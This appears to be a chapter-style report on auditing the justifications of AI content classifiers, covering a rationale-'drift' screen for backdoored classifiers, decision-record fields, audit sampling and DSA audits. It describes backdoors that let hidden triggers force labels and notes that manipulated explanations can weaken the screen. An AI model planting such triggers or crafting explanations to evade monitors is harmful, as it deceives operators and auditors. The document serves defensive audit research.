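Liu and Zou automated the check that takes the least work and used it to screen classifiers for backdoors, which are planted faults that let a hidden trigger force a label. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor because the classifier works normally when the trigger is absent. The tampered classifiers in the study labelled 84% to 97% of clean inputs correctly, but gave the attacker's label to at least 98.7% of inputs containing the trigger.

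The screen needs no access to the model's weights and no information about the trigger. It asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence rationale, then computes

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity)

Word overlap is the share of the rationale's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity compares the rationale with each clause of the input, gives more weight to rarer words, and takes the best match. Suppose the rationale is "User threatens to kill a colleague." Only one of its four content words, "kill", occurs in the stuck-process prompt, so the overlap is 0.25. If the best clause similarity is 0.20, the drift is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The rationale "Asks to kill a stuck server process" shares four of its five content words with the prompt, so its drift is at most 0.20.

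To decide how much drift is too much, Liu and Zou run the classifier on 256 clean examples and group them by the label it assigns. For each label, they set a threshold that about 5% of its clean examples exceed. Separate thresholds make sense because a guard model might explain "safe" with "Nothing here is harmful", which repeats nothing from the prompt. But rare labels leave few examples for setting a threshold. If the guard model labels only ten of the 256 examples unsafe, the threshold for "unsafe" has to be estimated from those ten. Liu and Zou set separate thresholds for labels with as few as four examples.

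The screen was tested on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with four kinds of backdoor and five datasets covering film reviews, question types, toxic comments and news topics. The AUROC, here the chance that a triggered input has a higher drift than a clean one, was at least 0.98 in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the screen rejected at most 3.7% of clean inputs. The worst result was 0.749, for one kind of backdoor in Qwen on news topics, where half of the triggered inputs got the attacker's label and passed the screen. The same kind of backdoor in Mistral gave 0.996, so the screen's success can depend on how a model writes its rationales.

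The 3.7% may be too low. According to Liu and Zou's notes on reproducing the results, they chose the cutoffs for this comparison afterwards, from the clean test inputs, which would guarantee a rate of at most 5%. In a smaller test, they set the cutoffs on the 256 examples and averaged the drift of five rationales per input. In one training run, this gave an AUROC of 0.898 for the combination with the worst result, but the screen rejected 7% of clean inputs.

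The signal also weakens when somebody has manipulated the explanations as well as the labels.

Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". High drift is a reason to examine a decision, but an auditor can't assume a decision is trustworthy because its drift is low. They found strong evidence of tampering using the first check and partial evidence using the second, and they call the third an open problem. An auditor can easily test a cause named in the justification, but has to guess what to change to find one that was left out.

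The screen would also miss both faults in the stuck-process example, because both guard models cite "kill", which is in the prompt, so the drift is low. A model can learn a faulty pattern from ordinary training data and still produce justifications that are fully grounded in the prompt.

### How much review work does a screen create?

Liu and Zou tested each classifier on 300 triggered inputs and 200 clean ones. A screen that catches all 300 and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones produces 306 flagged cases, of which 98% are real. In use, tampering would be much rarer. Suppose 10 of 100,000 decisions involve a trigger:

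- clean cases flagged: 0.03 × 99,990 ≈ 3,000
- tampered cases flagged: 10 at most
- share of flagged cases that are real: 10 / 3,010, or about one in 300

AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare tampering is. At 18 seconds per case, the average for the Snapchat moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' study, reviewing the 3,010 cases would take about 15 hours. Looking for a hidden fault would probably take much longer than judging a post, and at five minutes per case the review would take about 250 hours. A reviewer who has just seen 299 clean cases may also approve the next one without checking it carefully.

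A stricter threshold would reduce the load, but it would miss more tampered cases. It would also need more clean examples, because 256 are too few to show where the top 0.1% begins.

The operator could also run the second check on the flagged cases before anyone reads them. Liu and Zou's version takes up to 12 queries per input, so this would need about 36,000 queries, compared with 1.2 million for all the decisions. If it wrongly flagged 3% of clean cases, independently of the first check, only 90 clean cases would remain with the ten tampered ones. The real result would be worse, because a vague rationale is likely to fail both checks and the second check would miss some of the tampering. Liu and Zou instead run it on inputs that pass the first check, which catches some of the tampering the first check missed but gives reviewers more cases to read.

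### What should the operator record?

None of these checks is possible later unless the operator keeps the right information. The stuck-process decision could have this record:

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "How do I kill a stuck process on my server?" | All three checks need it |
| Label | Unsafe | The decision to explain |
| Probability and threshold | 0.75; block above 0.5 | How close the decision was |
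| Justification and time of writing | "Unsafe under clause 4: the user asks how to kill"; same time as the label | The claim to test |
| Policy clause | Clause 4: no help with killing or injuring people and animals | Comparing the reason with the rule |
| Policy version | Version 3 | The operator may have reworded clause 4 since |
| Model version and settings | Version 12, with its exact instructions | Rerunning the same classifier |
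| Reviewer's outcome | Overturned: clause 4 doesn't cover programs | Finding repeated mistakes |

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* includes the threshold because a reviewer has to reconstruct both the score and the policy applied to it. For example, a score of 0.75 would have passed under a threshold of 0.8. The Australian government's guidance on AI auditing, *Statement 4*, suggests also recording who modified a system, under what authority and why.

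Operators may prefer to store only metadata, such as the time and the model version, because prompts can contain private information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the choice between metadata and full content in its checklist for companies preparing for the EU AI Act. Metadata alone is not enough for justifications, because nobody can check a reason against an input that the operator did not keep. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a record for each use of a medical model. When an input such as a scan is too large to copy, the record holds an identifier that lets an auditor retrieve it. An operator worried about privacy could keep full inputs only for appeals and a random sample, and delete them after a fixed period.

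It matters when a justification was written, because some operators may generate one only when somebody appeals, perhaps with a newer model. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records should contain, points out that readers can't tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation.

Filling in every field doesn't make a record useful. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons from the EU's public database of moderation decisions, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised the count to 24. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts, which would pass an automated check for blanks. The best explanation was for the removal of a browser extension. It named two permissions that the extension requested but didn't use, which anyone with the extension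 could check. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked its grades.

A detailed record can also be false. Brandes rewrote an invented record of a disputed label so that the dissenting vote appeared to agree, and the false version passed all four of the study's automatic checks. Tamper-evident logs, like those discussed in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), can reveal later changes to a record but can't ensure that the original entry was true. To find a false entry, an auditor needs evidence that the entry's writer doesn't control, such as a rerun of the classifier.

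### Which decisions should the auditor test?

If the guard model labels 1% of prompts unsafe, a random sample of 500 decisions will contain about five blocked prompts. That is too few to judge the justifications for blocking, so the auditor could draw 250 decisions from each label. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) sampled similarly to test a language model that sorted passages of platforms' terms into categories. Because fewer than 4% of possible passage-category pairs were matches, they checked 60 passages to which the model had assigned a category and 15 to which it had assigned none. They acknowledge that 15 is too few to reveal much about what the model missed.

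The auditor then has to weight the results by how common each label is in use. Suppose reviewers find 50 mistakes among the 250 "unsafe" labels and one among the 250 "safe" labels. Mistakes make up 10.2% of the sample, but if 1% of labels in use are "unsafe", the error rate in use is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 0.6%.

The sample should also cover different languages, topics and policy clauses, since justifications could be reliable for English prompts and poor for Turkish ones. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of sampling for audits of online platforms and warns that the groups can become too small. With five languages, ten clauses and two labels, a sample of 500 contains only five decisions per group on average. The paper also recommends that at least two people judge each case and that a team of experts settle disagreements.

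In an audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), the accounting firm EY checked whether the store gave users the reasons that the Digital Services Act requires. EY inspected a sample notice and the code configuration of the system that generates the notices, and concluded that the store complied. The procedures EY describes test whether a notice contains the required information, but not whether the stated reason caused the decision.

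EY counted an error rate above 5% as material. Its samples usually contained 5 to 25 items, but could grow to 60 when the conclusion depended on a single test. If 5% of notices are faulty, a sample of 25 will miss them all 28% of the time (0.95²⁵), and a sample of 60 will miss them all 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Small samples do find common faults. In a sample of 30 replies to people who had reported content, EY found two that didn't mention how to challenge the decision. But if 10 of 100,000 decisions were tampered with, a sample of 60 would have only a 0.6% chance of including any of them, so finding rare faults requires a screen.

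EY also relied on Google's own definitions of vague legal terms. For example, "timely" meant processing at least 80% of notices within ten business days. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) lists the publication of such benchmarks as one of the few useful disclosures in the first round of these audits. Publication lets readers see whether a benchmark makes a test too easy. If an operator defined an "accurate reason" as one that cites a policy clause, the attacker story would pass if it cited clause 7.

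The auditor should run each sampled input several times. If all ten runs label the stuck-process prompt unsafe, but six justifications cite clause 4 and four cite clause 7, the rule the user sees cited depends partly on chance. Repeated runs also show how often the label changes when the input stays the same, which gives a baseline for the third check.

### Patterns across many justifications

An auditor can find recurring errors by grouping overturned labels by the word their justifications cite. For example, one justification might read "Unsafe under clause 4: the user asks how to kill". If 300 of 1,000 overturned labels cite "kill", the developer knows to check how the classifier handles that word. Appeals can supply many overturned labels. Agence Europe reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that 30% of those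 decisions were overturned. People who appeal aren't typical, so the auditor also needs a random sample of uncontested decisions.

Repeated wording is another pattern that an auditor can find only by comparing records. Brandes published five example records on subjects ranging from a label dispute to the admission of software, and later noticed that all five gave identical instructions for challenging the decision. Each record passed the automatic checks. Similarly, if a guard model gives the same justification for 10,000 different prompts, users learn little from it about their own prompts.

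A reason can be true every time it is given and still be nearly useless. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of the statements in the EU database refer to a breach of the platform's own terms, not a law. They point out that a platform can always truthfully choose the catch-all category for such breaches, because anything its terms prohibit is also a breach of those terms.

Totals can also conflict with other evidence. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. That total was hard to believe, even though any one of the entries might have been correct.

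To find causes that justifications never mention, the auditor has to group the inputs. Comparing many paired applications revealed unmentioned biases in this way. For the guard model that reacts to missing capitals, the auditor could compare how often it blocks lower-case prompts and ordinary prompts on the same subjects. If it blocks far more of the lower-case ones, the auditor can restore the capitals in a few hundred of them, rerun the model and count how many labels change.
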